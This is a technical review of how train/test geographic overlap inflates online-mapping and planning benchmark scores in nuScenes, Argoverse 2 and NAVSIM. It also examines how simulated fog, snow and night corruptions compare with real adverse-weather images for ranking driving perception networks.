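Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples in nuScenes lie within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities, the figures are 45.0% and 41.9%. Both datasets split their recordings by time, which is reasonable for detecting vehicles because it keeps the same car in the same position from appearing in both training and test data.

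The researchers drew new borders by hand so that the training, validation and test sets cover different streets in the same cities, a split they call near extrapolation. Each set has a similar mix of neighbourhoods and, in nuScenes, of weather and daylight. Only about 1% of nuScenes samples lie within 5 metres of training data, all near a border. Removing every test sample within 60 metres of training data lowered the score of MapTRv2, a widely used mapping network, by just 0.4 points.

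They also made far extrapolation splits, which hold out whole cities or districts. These are MapTRv2's scores with cameras alone:

| Split | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, test set | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Near extrapolation, test set | 26.2% | 55.2% |
| Far extrapolation, mean over held-out areas | 21.4% | 45.5% |

Every mapping network in the study scored lower on the near split, by more than 35 points on average on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. Even with LiDAR, MapTRv2 fell from 65.8% to 20.1% on nuScenes. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, retrained the camera version and found a similar drop on the validation sets, from 61.0% on the original split to 25.0% on the near one.

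The old and new test sets contain different streets, and the new ones could be harder. In *AerialFusionMapNet*, Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) avoided retraining by dividing the original nuScenes validation set according to how much of each scene's area the training data covered. Their network scored 87.2% where coverage was high, 62.8% where it was partial and 54.0% where there was little or none. The last group has only 283 samples, or about seven drives, but its score is close to the 54.7% that the method reached after training and testing on separate streets. The network also uses aerial photos, which are identical in training and test for a shared street, so the gap may be larger than it would be for a network that uses only cameras.

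### New streets compared with new districts

On nuScenes, MapTRv2's score drops 46.5 points when it is tested on new streets in familiar cities, and another 4.8 when whole districts are held out. The first step accounts for about nine tenths of the total loss. On Argoverse 2, the two drops are almost equal, at 10.1 and 9.7 points. These comparisons are rough because each step changes both the evaluation streets and the training data.

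The nuScenes far split is also less demanding than its name suggests, because MapTRv2 is never tested on a city that is completely new to it. One version tests on One-North and the other on Queenstown and Holland Village, all in Singapore, and both versions train on Boston and part of Singapore. On Argoverse 2, the held-out areas are whole cities, either Miami, Pittsburgh or the other four together.

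Another test found a larger loss in new districts. In *PreSight*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2024) trained the StreamMapNet network on Boston and Queenstown and tested it in the other two Singapore districts. It scored 11.1% over an area of 100 by 50 metres. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists 23.0% for the same network and area size on a split with new streets in familiar districts. PreSight used fewer training scenes, but that probably doesn't explain a score about half as high.

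Training on Argoverse 2 may lead to better results on new streets than training on nuScenes because Argoverse 2 covers a larger area (about 17 km², compared with 5 km²) and more varied cities. A network trained on few streets is less likely to learn general rules about roads.

### Roads that no camera could see

Some of the correct predictions would be very hard to make from the images. Lilja and colleagues show a scene in which MapTR, the predecessor of MapTRv2, drew a side road that was hidden in all the camera images and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers. MapTR used only the current images, so it couldn't have got these lines from earlier ones. When trained on the near split, it drew neither correctly.

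A network can sometimes infer a hidden line from the width of the road or the lanes beyond it, so single examples prove little. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured the effect of repeated streets using NAVSIM, a planning benchmark made from nuPlan recordings. They trained two versions of LTF, a camera-only planner that also predicts a map, one on the original split and one on a geographically disjoint split, and tested both on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. About 65% of the map area was outside the camera images or hidden behind something.

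| IoU of LTF's map | Road, visible | Road, hidden | Lane centre lines, visible | Lane centre lines, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original split | 63.4% | 59.4% | 24.5% | 26.3% |
| Trained on the disjoint split | 53.8% | 39.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

The original version is almost as accurate on hidden road as on visible road, and slightly more accurate on hidden centre lines than on visible ones. The disjoint version loses much more accuracy in hidden areas, though it still gets some hidden road right, presumably by inference. In one scene, the labels omit an area that looks drivable in the images. The original version also omitted it, but the disjoint version drew it.

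### Four times as many images of the same streets

Mapping networks usually train only on the nuScenes frames that have labelled objects. Map labels need only the car's position, so Lilja and colleagues could use four times as many frames from the same drives. With a similar number of training steps, the extra frames raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the near split.

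Images of new streets helped more. Adding the near split's validation streets to its training set increased the number of samples by only about a fifth but raised the test score from 26.2% to 28.7%. Extra views of a street evidently help a network reproduce that street far more than they help it map others.

However, memorized places may not explain the whole gap. Hubbertz and colleagues point out that validation scenes close to the training data also tend to have more familiar road shapes. They compared scenes within 5 metres of a training sample with more distant scenes whose roads were equally similar to something in training. MapTRv2's median error in line shape was still 25% higher in the distant scenes on nuScenes and 7% higher on Argoverse 2. For another network, MapQR, it was 57% and 14% higher.

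For comparison, MapTRv2's median error more than doubles, from 1.94 on the original nuScenes split to 4.07 on the near one. Unfamiliar road shapes could account for much of the difference. But the matching probably also removes many scenes that repeat a training scene almost exactly, where memorization helps most, so 25% is likely an underestimate.

### Which conclusions survived

Lilja and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed largely the same on the new splits. The usual training settings, such as the learning rate, also worked about as well as the alternatives they tried.

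The ranking has held up less well for newer methods. Zheng and colleagues retrained several networks on the near split, including *DAMap* (2025) and MapTracker, which uses a memory of earlier frames. They also list scores on the original split, mostly from each method's own paper. All of these are validation scores:

| Method | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, near | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, near |
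|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 50.3% | 19.0% | 56.5% | 48.0% |
| MapTRv2 | 61.5% | 26.7% | 67.4% | 53.1% |
| *DAMap* | 62.8% | 25.5% | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| StreamMapNet | 63.4% | 26.1% | 70.3% | 50.7% |
| MapTracker | 76.1% | 27.5% | 76.9% | 52.7% |
| MapLightning | 77.7% | 35.3% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

MapTracker's lead over MapTRv2 on nuScenes shrinks from 14.6 points on the original split to 0.8 on the near one, and its lead on Argoverse 2 disappears. DAMap and StreamMapNet beat MapTRv2 on both original splits but lose to it on both near ones. The original split can also understate a method's advantage. MapLightning, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, leads MapTracker by 1.6 points on the original nuScenes split and by 7.8 on the near one. Some of these changes may come from differences in training, since the original and near scores come from different experiments.

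The case for depth supervision is weaker than it first appeared. It trains the network to estimate distances in the images as well as draw the map. Adding it to a basic MapTRv2 raised the score from 56.6% to 59.8% on the original nuScenes split, but Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain on the near split. On Argoverse 2's near split, the score stayed at 48.8%.

Depth supervision still helps on new streets when combined with two other training tasks, in which the network segments the camera images and the top-down view. Without depth supervision, the full MapTRv2's score drops from 26.7% to 25.5% on the near nuScenes split and from 61.5% to 59.2% on the original. The loss on the near split is smaller in points but slightly larger as a share of the score.

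### Are detection scores inflated too?

Zheng and colleagues keep the original split for object detection because moving objects, unlike lanes, don't stay in place between drives. There is some support for this in PreSight, where Yuan and colleagues gave networks stored information from earlier drives through the test districts and tested how well they predicted what occupied the space around the car. For one network, BEVDet, the score for fixed things such as road and vegetation rose from 38.2% to 50.5%, while the score for vehicles, people and other objects stayed at 24.4%.

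But detection scores also fall on new streets. Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive, a planner that detects objects and draws a map, on both nuScenes splits. Its detection mAP dropped from 41.8% to 32.8% (a relative loss of 22%), and its mapping score dropped from 55.1% to 22.3% (a relative loss of 59%).

Overlap may cause part of the detection loss. Parked cars, barriers and traffic cones can stay in place between drives, and a familiar background may make a moving car easier to detect. But the two versions were tested on different scenes, so the new scenes may just contain harder objects. Detection scores seem less inflated than mapping scores, but we can't tell by how much from this result. Testing both versions on the same scenes, as in the NAVSIM experiment, would give a clearer answer.

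That experiment did find inflation for planning. On the same scenes, three planners that use cameras or LiDAR scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had trained on the disjoint split. A planner without sensors scored only 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive had the largest drop. Its score fell by 6.9 points where a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere.

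Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had reached a different conclusion. When they removed the test locations from the training data of DrivoR, another planner, its overall score rose slightly. Their benchmark partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes, whereas Poh and colleagues tested on real recordings. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of two other planners, both lost about 11 points there and less than one elsewhere. The planner without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so unfamiliar driving situations probably explain some of the drop.

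### What mapping papers use now

Recent mapping papers increasingly test on separate streets, but not all do. DAMap and *Learning Global Representation from Queries for Vectorized HD Map Construction* (2025) use the original nuScenes split. *PredMapNet* (2026) reports results on both splits, but uses the original one to evaluate its individual components. Together, the components raise the score from 74.7% to 76.3%, each adding less than a point. Gains this small on familiar streets are weak evidence that a component would help on new ones.

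*SDTagNet* (2025), *Mapping like a Skeptic* (2025) and *D2HDMap* (2026) use disjoint splits for their main nuScenes results, as do Lengerer and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Kim, Lee and colleagues in *ReSMap* (2026). Disjoint splits matter even more when a network receives extra information about its location. *SDTagNet* adds ordinary navigation maps to the camera images and finds that they worsen overfitting to familiar places when training and test streets overlap.

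Some of these papers use the near split, while others use an earlier disjoint split that StreamMapNet adopted. MapTracker scores 40.3% on the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes and 27.5% on the near split, so scores from the two splits aren't comparable, even though both test on new streets.

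## How fog, rain, snow and darkness are simulated

Researchers can add weather to recordings that already have labels, but they have to film a new city. The simplest methods change pixel values with a short formula, regardless of what the picture shows. Others use the distance to each object, and some render the whole street on a computer.

### The 15 common corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the 15 effects that Cityscapes-C later adopted. They were designed for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos. Three add noise and four add blur. Four are classed as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four as digital (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each effect has five severities, and the benchmark applies one effect at a time. Networks are not supposed to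 be trained on these images, because the benchmark is meant to test them on disturbances that were not in their training data.

The software library yamle includes an adapted copy of the code, which shows how each weather effect changes a photo. The examples below use the settings for severity 3 on images of ordinary size, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The fog algorithm generates a random cloud pattern f, with values between 0 and 1, and lays it over the photo. If the brightest pixel in the photo is 1, the calculation is

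new brightness = (old brightness + 2.5 × f) / 3.5

Suppose a dark car (0.2) stands in front of a light wall (0.8) where f is 0.5. The car becomes 0.41 and the wall 0.59, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.17. Distance has no effect, so a car 5 metres away fades exactly as much as one 100 metres away. In real fog, the nearer car would look almost normal. The severities also don't correspond to any visibility in metres. Severities 3 and 4 remove the same amount of contrast and differ only in the texture of the clouds.

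Snow takes more steps:

1. The algorithm fills a layer with random grey values, enlarges the grains and deletes all but the brightest, which become the flakes.
2. It blurs the layer in one direction, within 45 degrees of vertical, to turn the flakes into streaks.
3. It lightens the photo, changing a grey pixel of brightness g to 1.15g + 0.15.
4. It adds the streaks to the photo twice, the second time with the layer rotated by 180 degrees.

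Real snow settles on the ground and hides the kerb, but the simulation doesn't reproduce this. If the road has a brightness of 0.2 and the pavement 0.3, step 3 changes them to 0.38 and 0.495, which makes the edge between them slightly clearer before the streaks are added.

Frost is even simpler to simulate. The code picks a photo of ice crystals, crops it at random and adds it to the image, with both at 70% strength. This imitates ice on a lens or window, so it looks little like a frosty street.

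The "brightness" effect only makes images lighter. It separates each pixel's colour from its brightness value and adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value, depending on the severity. At severity 3, a pixel with a value of 0.2 rises to 0.5 and everything above 0.7 reaches the maximum, so the image looks like an overexposed photo. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses this effect as the counterpart of ACDC's night images, and unsurprisingly the scores on the two agree poorly.

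None of the 15 effects turns day into night. Two of the noise effects imitate the noise a camera produces in low light, but they add it to a bright daytime photo. A real night image is both dark and noisy, with headlights, lit windows and a black sky. A newer set, 3D Common Corruptions, does include low light.

Rain is missing as well. The closest effect is spatter, one of four extra effects that researchers may use while choosing a model's settings. It draws pale turquoise drops on the image at severities 1 to 3 and brown mud at 4 and 5. This simulates a dirty windshield, but it doesn't make the road look wet or reflective.

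### Fog that thickens with distance

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, took distance into account when they made Foggy Cityscapes, two years before Dark Zurich. They used a standard optical model of daytime fog:

observed colour = scene colour × t + airlight × (1 − t)

t = exp(−β × distance)

Here t is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera. Airlight is the colour of the fog, which comes from daylight scattered towards the lens. The coefficient β sets how thick the fog is.

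With β = 0.02 per metre, t at 50 metres is exp(−1), or about 0.37. If the airlight has a brightness of 0.9, the brightness of the dark car from the earlier example becomes 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.64, and that of the light wall beside it becomes 0.86. The difference between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.22. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is about 3/β, or 150 metres here. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 km, so β has to be at least 0.003 per metre.

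The table shows how much of the original contrast survives at different distances, using the three values of β that researchers test most often:

| Distance | β = 0.005 (visibility 600 m) | β = 0.01 (300 m) | β = 0.02 (150 m) | Common-corruption fog, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 95% | 90% | 82% | 29% |
| 50 m | 78% | 61% | 37% | 29% |
| 100 m | 61% | 37% | 14% | 29% |
| 150 m | 47% | 22% | 5% | 29% |

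The common-corruption fog is far too thick near the car, and too thin in the distance compared with fog of 150-metre visibility. A network that handles one of these fogs well may therefore do badly in the other.

### Where the distances come from

The formula needs a distance for every pixel, and Cityscapes doesn't have a sensor that measures it. It has two cameras side by side, so software can estimate depth from how far each point shifts between the two images. These estimates contain large holes and serious errors. Sakaridis and colleagues repaired them as follows:

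1. They compared the colours of matched points in the two images and discarded the depth wherever the colours differed too much.
2. They divided the image into about 2,000 small regions of similar pixels and assumed that each one is roughly flat.
3. They fitted a plane to every region in which at least 60% of the pixels still had a usable depth.
4. They gave each remaining region the plane of another region that was close by and similar in colour.
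5. They calculated t from the completed distances and smoothed it without blurring across the edges in the photo.

Any remaining depth error makes the simulated fog too thick or too thin. If a car is 20 metres away and the software puts it at 60 metres, t at β = 0.02 is 0.30 instead of 0.67, and the car looks less than half as distinct as it should be. Step 4 could easily cause this where a grey car stands in front of a grey building. A later version of the method, in *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018), also uses the human labels, which mark where one object ends and another begins.

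### Sunny fog and faded noise

Most Cityscapes photos show a clear sky and many have sharp shadows, which look wrong under a layer of fog. The method also estimates the airlight from a single pixel, which sometimes isn't sky. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only the photos with an overcast sky and a correctly chosen pixel. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images passed. They also added fog to 20,000 coarsely labelled images without filtering them.

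The model assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and the airlight is the same across the image. The researchers point out that the second assumption generally holds only by day. At night, street lamps and headlights make the fog glow in some places and leave it dark in others. In real fog, even by day, drivers switch on their lights, the road is often damp and drops collect on the windshield, but Foggy Cityscapes doesn't simulate any of these effects.

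The fog formula also gets camera noise wrong. In a real photo, the sensor adds noise after the light has passed through the fog, so the noise can hide a faint, distant car. The formula is applied to a finished photo, so it fades the noise along with the car. The car therefore stands out from the noise almost as well as before, and a network may be able to detect traces of it that a real camera would have lost.

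### Missing and false LiDAR points

A LiDAR pulse has to cross the fog twice, so the exponent in its formula doubles:

received power = power in clear air × exp(−2 × α × distance)

The coefficient α plays the same role as β. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) applies a fog simulator built on this law to scans from a virtual LiDAR. In its densest fog, α is 0.06 per metre and visibility is 50 metres. A LiDAR return keeps 30% of its strength from 10 metres away and less than 3% from 30 metres away. A camera 30 metres away would still receive 17% of the object's light.

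The simulator then compares this weakened return with the light that the droplets send back. If the object's return is stronger, the point stays where it was and only its recorded intensity drops. If the droplets' return is stronger, the simulator moves the point to a position in the fog nearer the sensor, so a car, for example, loses a point and a false one appears in mid-air. In the densest fog, the scans contain almost nothing beyond 36 metres, which is broadly in line with the 25 metres that Seeing Through Fog measured in the fog chamber with a different LiDAR.

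Fog droplets are so small and numerous that a formula for their average effect is enough. Snowfall needs a different model because a single flake close to the sensor can block part of a LiDAR beam and return its own echo. A snowfall simulator can scatter virtual flakes around the LiDAR, calculate which ones each beam hits, and compare their echoes with the echo from the object behind them.

Neither model changes the ground, so both omit snow cover and reflections from wet roads. Robo3D, a benchmark of corrupted LiDAR scans, treats wet ground as a separate corruption. Tests that corrupt camera images and LiDAR scans together, such as nuScenes-C, also have to match the severity of the two. Pairing a scan in thick fog with an image in light haze would make the LiDAR look worse than it is.

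### FogDrive's rendered streets

A fully computer-generated street scene provides the exact distance to everything in it. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, used these distances to make Foggy Synscapes, a set of 25,000 rendered scenes with fog. FogDrive adds fog to its camera images with the same software and extends the idea to other sensors.

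Panwar and colleagues recorded 666 drives of 20 seconds each in CARLA, a driving simulator, for a total of about 133,000 frames from six virtual towns. Each frame has four camera views, a LiDAR scan and radar data. The images and scans come in four versions, one clear and three with fog that reduces visibility to about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The fog is equally thick for camera and LiDAR because both use the same coefficient. The radar data are the same in all four versions because fog barely affects radar.

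The researchers trained a detector, YOLOv8m, on clear images and tested it on all four versions. They also tried removing the fog first with an image-processing method from 2009, and training a separate detector on each density. The table gives mAP for vehicles, at a required overlap of 50%:

| Detector | Clear | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 69.2% | 56.1% | 45.9% | 27.2% |
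| Trained on clear images, fog removed before detection | – | 62.7% | 55.7% | 43.8% |
| Trained on the same fog | – | 69.3% | 71.6% | 64.7% |

The detector trained on clear images mostly fails by missing vehicles. It finds 62% of vehicles in clear weather and 25% in the densest fog. The share of its detections that are correct falls less, from 81% to 69%.

The detector trained on fog scores slightly higher with visibility of 100 metres than the original detector does in clear weather. Panwar and colleagues say this is because the labels extend only to 100 metres, so all the labelled vehicles are still visible, while the fog fades the distracting background. That may be right for the two lighter fogs, but it doesn't explain why the score is still 64.7% when visibility is 50 metres and half of the labelled range lies beyond it.

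Faded noise could be part of the explanation. At 80 metres in the densest fog, an object keeps 0.8% of its contrast, which is at most two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In a real photo, noise would easily hide a difference that small. FogDrive stores its images without compression losses, so a network trained on them could learn to use the difference. Another possible explanation is that most of the labelled vehicles are close to the car.

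With LiDAR, training on the same fog density as the test recovers much less performance. The detector TransFusion-L, trained on light fog, scores 91.3% in light fog and 75.5% in dense fog. Training it on dense fog raises the dense-fog score only to 76.4%, presumably because training can't restore the missing points. The test covers only vehicles within 40 metres, because dense fog leaves almost no returns beyond that. It therefore excludes the vehicles that fog affects most.

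Panwar and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of densities, which scored best in five of six comparisons. But most of the leads are under 2 points, and differences that small are hard to trust because, for each score, the researchers chose the version of the network that did best on the test scenes.

Adding radar to the camera and LiDAR raised mAP by 1.0 points in light fog, 1.3 in moderate fog and 0.8 in dense fog. It is odd that the gain was smallest in dense fog, since fog doesn't affect radar and it should help most when the camera and LiDAR are failing. The virtual radar faces forward and covers only 43% of the labelled vehicles within range, which limits how much it can help. It also doesn't record how strongly each object reflects, information that many detectors rely on.

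Half of FogDrive's drives take place at night, but Panwar and colleagues describe only one formula for simulating fog in camera images, and it uses the same airlight across the whole image. The night scenes therefore probably lack the glow around lamps and headlights that makes night fog hard to see through. The labels don't include pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and the dataset has no rain or snow yet. SHIFT, a much larger dataset from the same simulator, varies the weather continuously but doesn't show the same scene at several fixed fog densities.

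### Restyling with generative models

The methods so far require someone to describe the weather's effects in formulas. Generative models, such as the CycleGAN used with Dark Zurich and the diffusion model in CityGen, learn these effects from photos instead. In principle, they can reproduce anything the formulas leave out, including a black sky, wet reflections and snow on the pavement, as long as their training photos show it.

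Generated images are harder to use as a test. A generative model has no equivalent of β, so "twice as much snow" has no exact meaning. The model may also erase a distant pedestrian or add a car, making the original labels wrong. CityGen reduces this risk by drawing along the outlines of the labelled boxes, but a network could still lose points for correctly reporting what the new image shows. Brightness and fog formulas never move or replace anything, so the labels stay in the right place.

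### What Cityscapes-C found

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them to the Cityscapes validation set. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, scored 36.4% AP on the original images and averaged a third of that, 12.2%, over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. This AP is averaged over required overlaps from 50% to 95%, which makes it stricter than FogDrive's. On COCO, a collection of everyday photos, the same kind of detector kept half its AP, falling from 36.3% to 18.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the many small objects in street scenes.

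The average says less about winter than the subtitle suggests, because 11 of the 15 effects are noise, blur or digital distortions. Of the other four, one makes the image lighter and another imitates ice on the lens. Michaelis and colleagues also tested the detector on Foggy Cityscapes, which isolates a single kind of weather:

| Training images | Original | Cityscapes-C, average | Fog, β = 0.005 | Fog, β = 0.01 | Fog, β = 0.02 |
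|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 36.4% | 12.2% | 30.2% | 25.1% | 18.7% |
| Cityscapes in the style of paintings | 28.5% | 14.7% | 26.2% | 24.7% | 22.5% |
| Both | 36.3% | 17.2% | 32.2% | 29.9% | 26.2% |

Even fog with a visibility of 150 metres lowers the score less than the average corruption does. The score on the original images matches the one in the Cityscapes-C test, so the researchers apparently used the whole validation set, including the sunny photos that Sakaridis and colleagues had rejected as unrealistic. They also count Foggy Cityscapes among their "natural" distortions, although its fog comes from a formula.

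Copying the brushwork of a random painting onto a street photo destroys the fine texture of cars and people but keeps their shapes. A detector trained on both the original and altered photos loses almost nothing on clear images and gains 7.5 points in the thickest fog, although its training images contained no fog. These tests therefore evidently expose the original detector's reliance on texture that noise, blur and fog all remove.

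This fits a result on PASCAL VOC, another collection of everyday photos, where the effects that changed the pixels most were not the ones that reduced the detector's performance most. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave edges and other small details in place, and the detector still worked fairly well with them. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, changes only a few pixels but reduced performance drastically. This noise comes from errors in transmitting or storing the image, so the most damaging effects in a corruption benchmark can have little to do with the weather.

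Better networks can help less on corrupted images than their scores on clear images suggest. On COCO, a larger feature-extraction network raised Faster R-CNN by 5.0 points on the original photos and 5.2 on the corrupted ones, so corruption still lowered the score by about as many points. Cascade R-CNN instead improves the later stages, which draw the boxes. It gained 4.1 points on the original photos but only 1.9 on the corrupted ones, because those stages can do little with features that the corruption has already damaged.

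*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) repeated such tests with 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, mainly on everyday photos. Over the years, accuracy had risen faster on clean images than under the worst corruption. Transformer-based segmentation models withstood the corruptions clearly better than convolutional ones, but even InternImage, one of the most robust models, lost a lot of accuracy.

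## Whether simulated corruptions rank models as real weather does

Simulated snow that looks nothing like real snow could still help an engineer choose between two networks if it correctly predicts which will do better in winter. Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether Cityscapes-C ranks segmentation models in the right order.

### Two sets of scores

The researchers took networks trained on Cityscapes and scored each on the 15 common corruptions and on ACDC's real fog, night, rain and snow. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and feature extractor, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), some of them at two image crop sizes. They applied every corruption at severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

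They then calculated the Pearson correlation, r, between the two sets of scores:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the mIoU of network i on the corrupted images, yᵢ is its mIoU on the real ones, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all networks. The correlation r is positive if networks that score above average on one test tend to do so on the other. It reaches 1 when the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line. Its square, r², called the shared variance, is the fraction of the variation in one set of scores that a straight line can predict from the other.

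A correlation r also gives a rough idea of how often the simulation would pick the better of two networks. If the scores are normally distributed, the probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is 50%, the same as guessing, when r is 0.

| Simulated | Real (ACDC) | r | Shared variance | Chance of picking the better network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
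| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

There is no row for real rain because none of the 15 corruptions simulates rain. The overall result changes little with other measures of accuracy. The correlations are 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for the share of correct pixels.

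Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that "we do not need to go into the wild" to capture such images, but their own results for fog and night contradict this. Someone choosing a network for night driving by its brightness score would do only slightly better than chance. In the paper's conclusion, they are more careful and name fog and brightness as gaps in current benchmarks. The companion benchmark, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, however, counts even these weak correlations as a further reason not to collect real images.

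The correlations are also imprecise. If the 26 networks were unrelated, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.53 to 0.89 for the overall correlation, −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and −0.13 to 0.60 for night. But many are related (six are versions of SegFormer and five of InternImage, differing in size), so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### The right order but the wrong drop

A correlation does not show whether the simulation lowers scores by the right amount. Suppose three networks score 70%, 60% and 50% on simulated snow and 50%, 40% and 30% on real snow. The correlation is 1, but the simulated scores are all 20 points too high. If the real scores were 42%, 40% and 38%, the correlation would still be 1, but the choice of network would matter little on real snow.

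A fitted line could convert simulated scores into real ones, but fitting it requires real images. Without them, a high correlation can help someone choose a network but not decide whether it is safe to use in snow. Agnihotri and colleagues limit their claim to relative comparisons in one caption, but not in the sentence about going into the wild.

Even between two simulations, a strong correlation in average scores can hide severe failures. The detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests detectors on the 15 common corruptions and on a newer set, 3D Common Corruptions, which takes distance into account. Average scores on the two sets correlate very strongly, but the detectors fail almost completely on a few of the newer effects, including fog.

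### Predicting fog without any fog

The correlation between Cityscapes-C and ACDC could be high even if the corruptions had nothing to do with weather, because a good network may do well on every test. Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that versions of DeepLabv3+ with better clean scores often withstood corruption better too. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also found a positive link between clean and corrupted scores.

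Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well clean Cityscapes scores predict ACDC scores, which is an obvious check. They also show individual networks only as points in plots, so readers can't tell from the paper whether scores on simulated corruptions still correlate with ACDC scores among networks with similar clean accuracy.

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* does include the clean baseline. The researchers tested 40 networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, on clean, simulated and real images. These are the correlations with the real scores:

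| Test images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Cityscapes | 0.78 | – | – | below 0.43 |
| Common-corruption fog | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| Fog that thickens with distance | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| TSIT, a generator trained on real bad-weather images | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

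Testing a network on images with simulated fog from the common corruptions predicts how well it will perform in real fog less accurately than testing it on clean images does. Clean images were therefore the better test for choosing a network.

The two studies differ on how poor a guide it is, with a correlation of 0.70 here and 0.349 in the 2025 study. They tested different networks and may have used different severities. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because the confidence interval for 0.70 with 40 networks is 0.50 to 0.83, which overlaps the interval for 0.349.

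The fog that thickens with distance, made with the method behind Foggy Cityscapes, does better than both. But it beats clean images by only 0.04, which is a small difference for a sample of 40 networks.

A partial correlation would measure how much the simulated score adds for someone who already knows the clean one:

partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

where a is the correlation between simulated and real scores, b between clean and real scores, and c between simulated and clean scores. For common-corruption fog, a is 0.70 and b is 0.78, but the paper doesn't give c. If c were 0.9, the partial correlation would be zero, so the simulated fog would add no information at all. With the same c, it would be 0.43 for the fog that thickens with distance and 0.69 for SDXL's generated fog.

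### Generated night images

Night is different because clean scores predict it poorly. Scores on images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 have a correlation of 0.85 with real night scores, while the correlation for clean scores is less than half that. So a general tendency for good networks to do well everywhere can't explain much of the result at night, and the generated images must contain something that daytime photos lack.

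The researchers made them as follows:

1. They trained an add-on to Stable Diffusion, called ControlNet, to draw Cityscapes-like street scenes from label maps, which show the class of every pixel.
2. They gave it the label maps of the Cityscapes validation images, with a caption that ended in a condition such as "in night".
3. They scored the 40 networks on the resulting images, using the original maps as labels.

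About 500 images were enough for a stable correlation. The method uses no real images from ACDC, although Stable Diffusion had already learned to depict night from a huge collection of images. Generated night scenes can have black skies and lit windows, which probably explains most of their advantage over the brightness effect.

This approach also works for a new country. Scores on SDXL images with captions ending in "in india" have a correlation of 0.93 with scores on real Indian roads, compared with 0.71 for images from the smaller generator. Scores on clean images already predict the Indian scores fairly well, so the generated images add less than they do at night.

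The generated images are much less reliable for single classes. In fog, the correlation is 0.83 for truck and 0.73 for car, but 0.33 for pole and traffic sign, 0.27 for rider, 0.25 for motorcycle and 0.03 for wall. The mean is therefore a poor guide to performance on small objects, which are among those that real fog affects most. The correlation for buses at night is 0.32, which the researchers link to how rarely buses appear in those images.

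### Looking like snow and predicting snow

A simulation can predict real scores without resembling real weather. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* also compares the images themselves, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a network extracts from them. The distance between clean Cityscapes images and ACDC's snow images is 194.8. Adding common-corruption snow to the Cityscapes images increases it to 210.7, so by this measure it makes them less like real snow. But simulated snow had the highest correlation in the 2025 study, 0.867.

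Measured by FID, TSIT's night images are also farther from real night images than clean daytime photos are (254.2 compared with 236.5), yet model scores on them have a correlation of 0.83 with scores on real night images. FID is a crude measure here because, as the researchers point out, it is also affected by differences in street layout.

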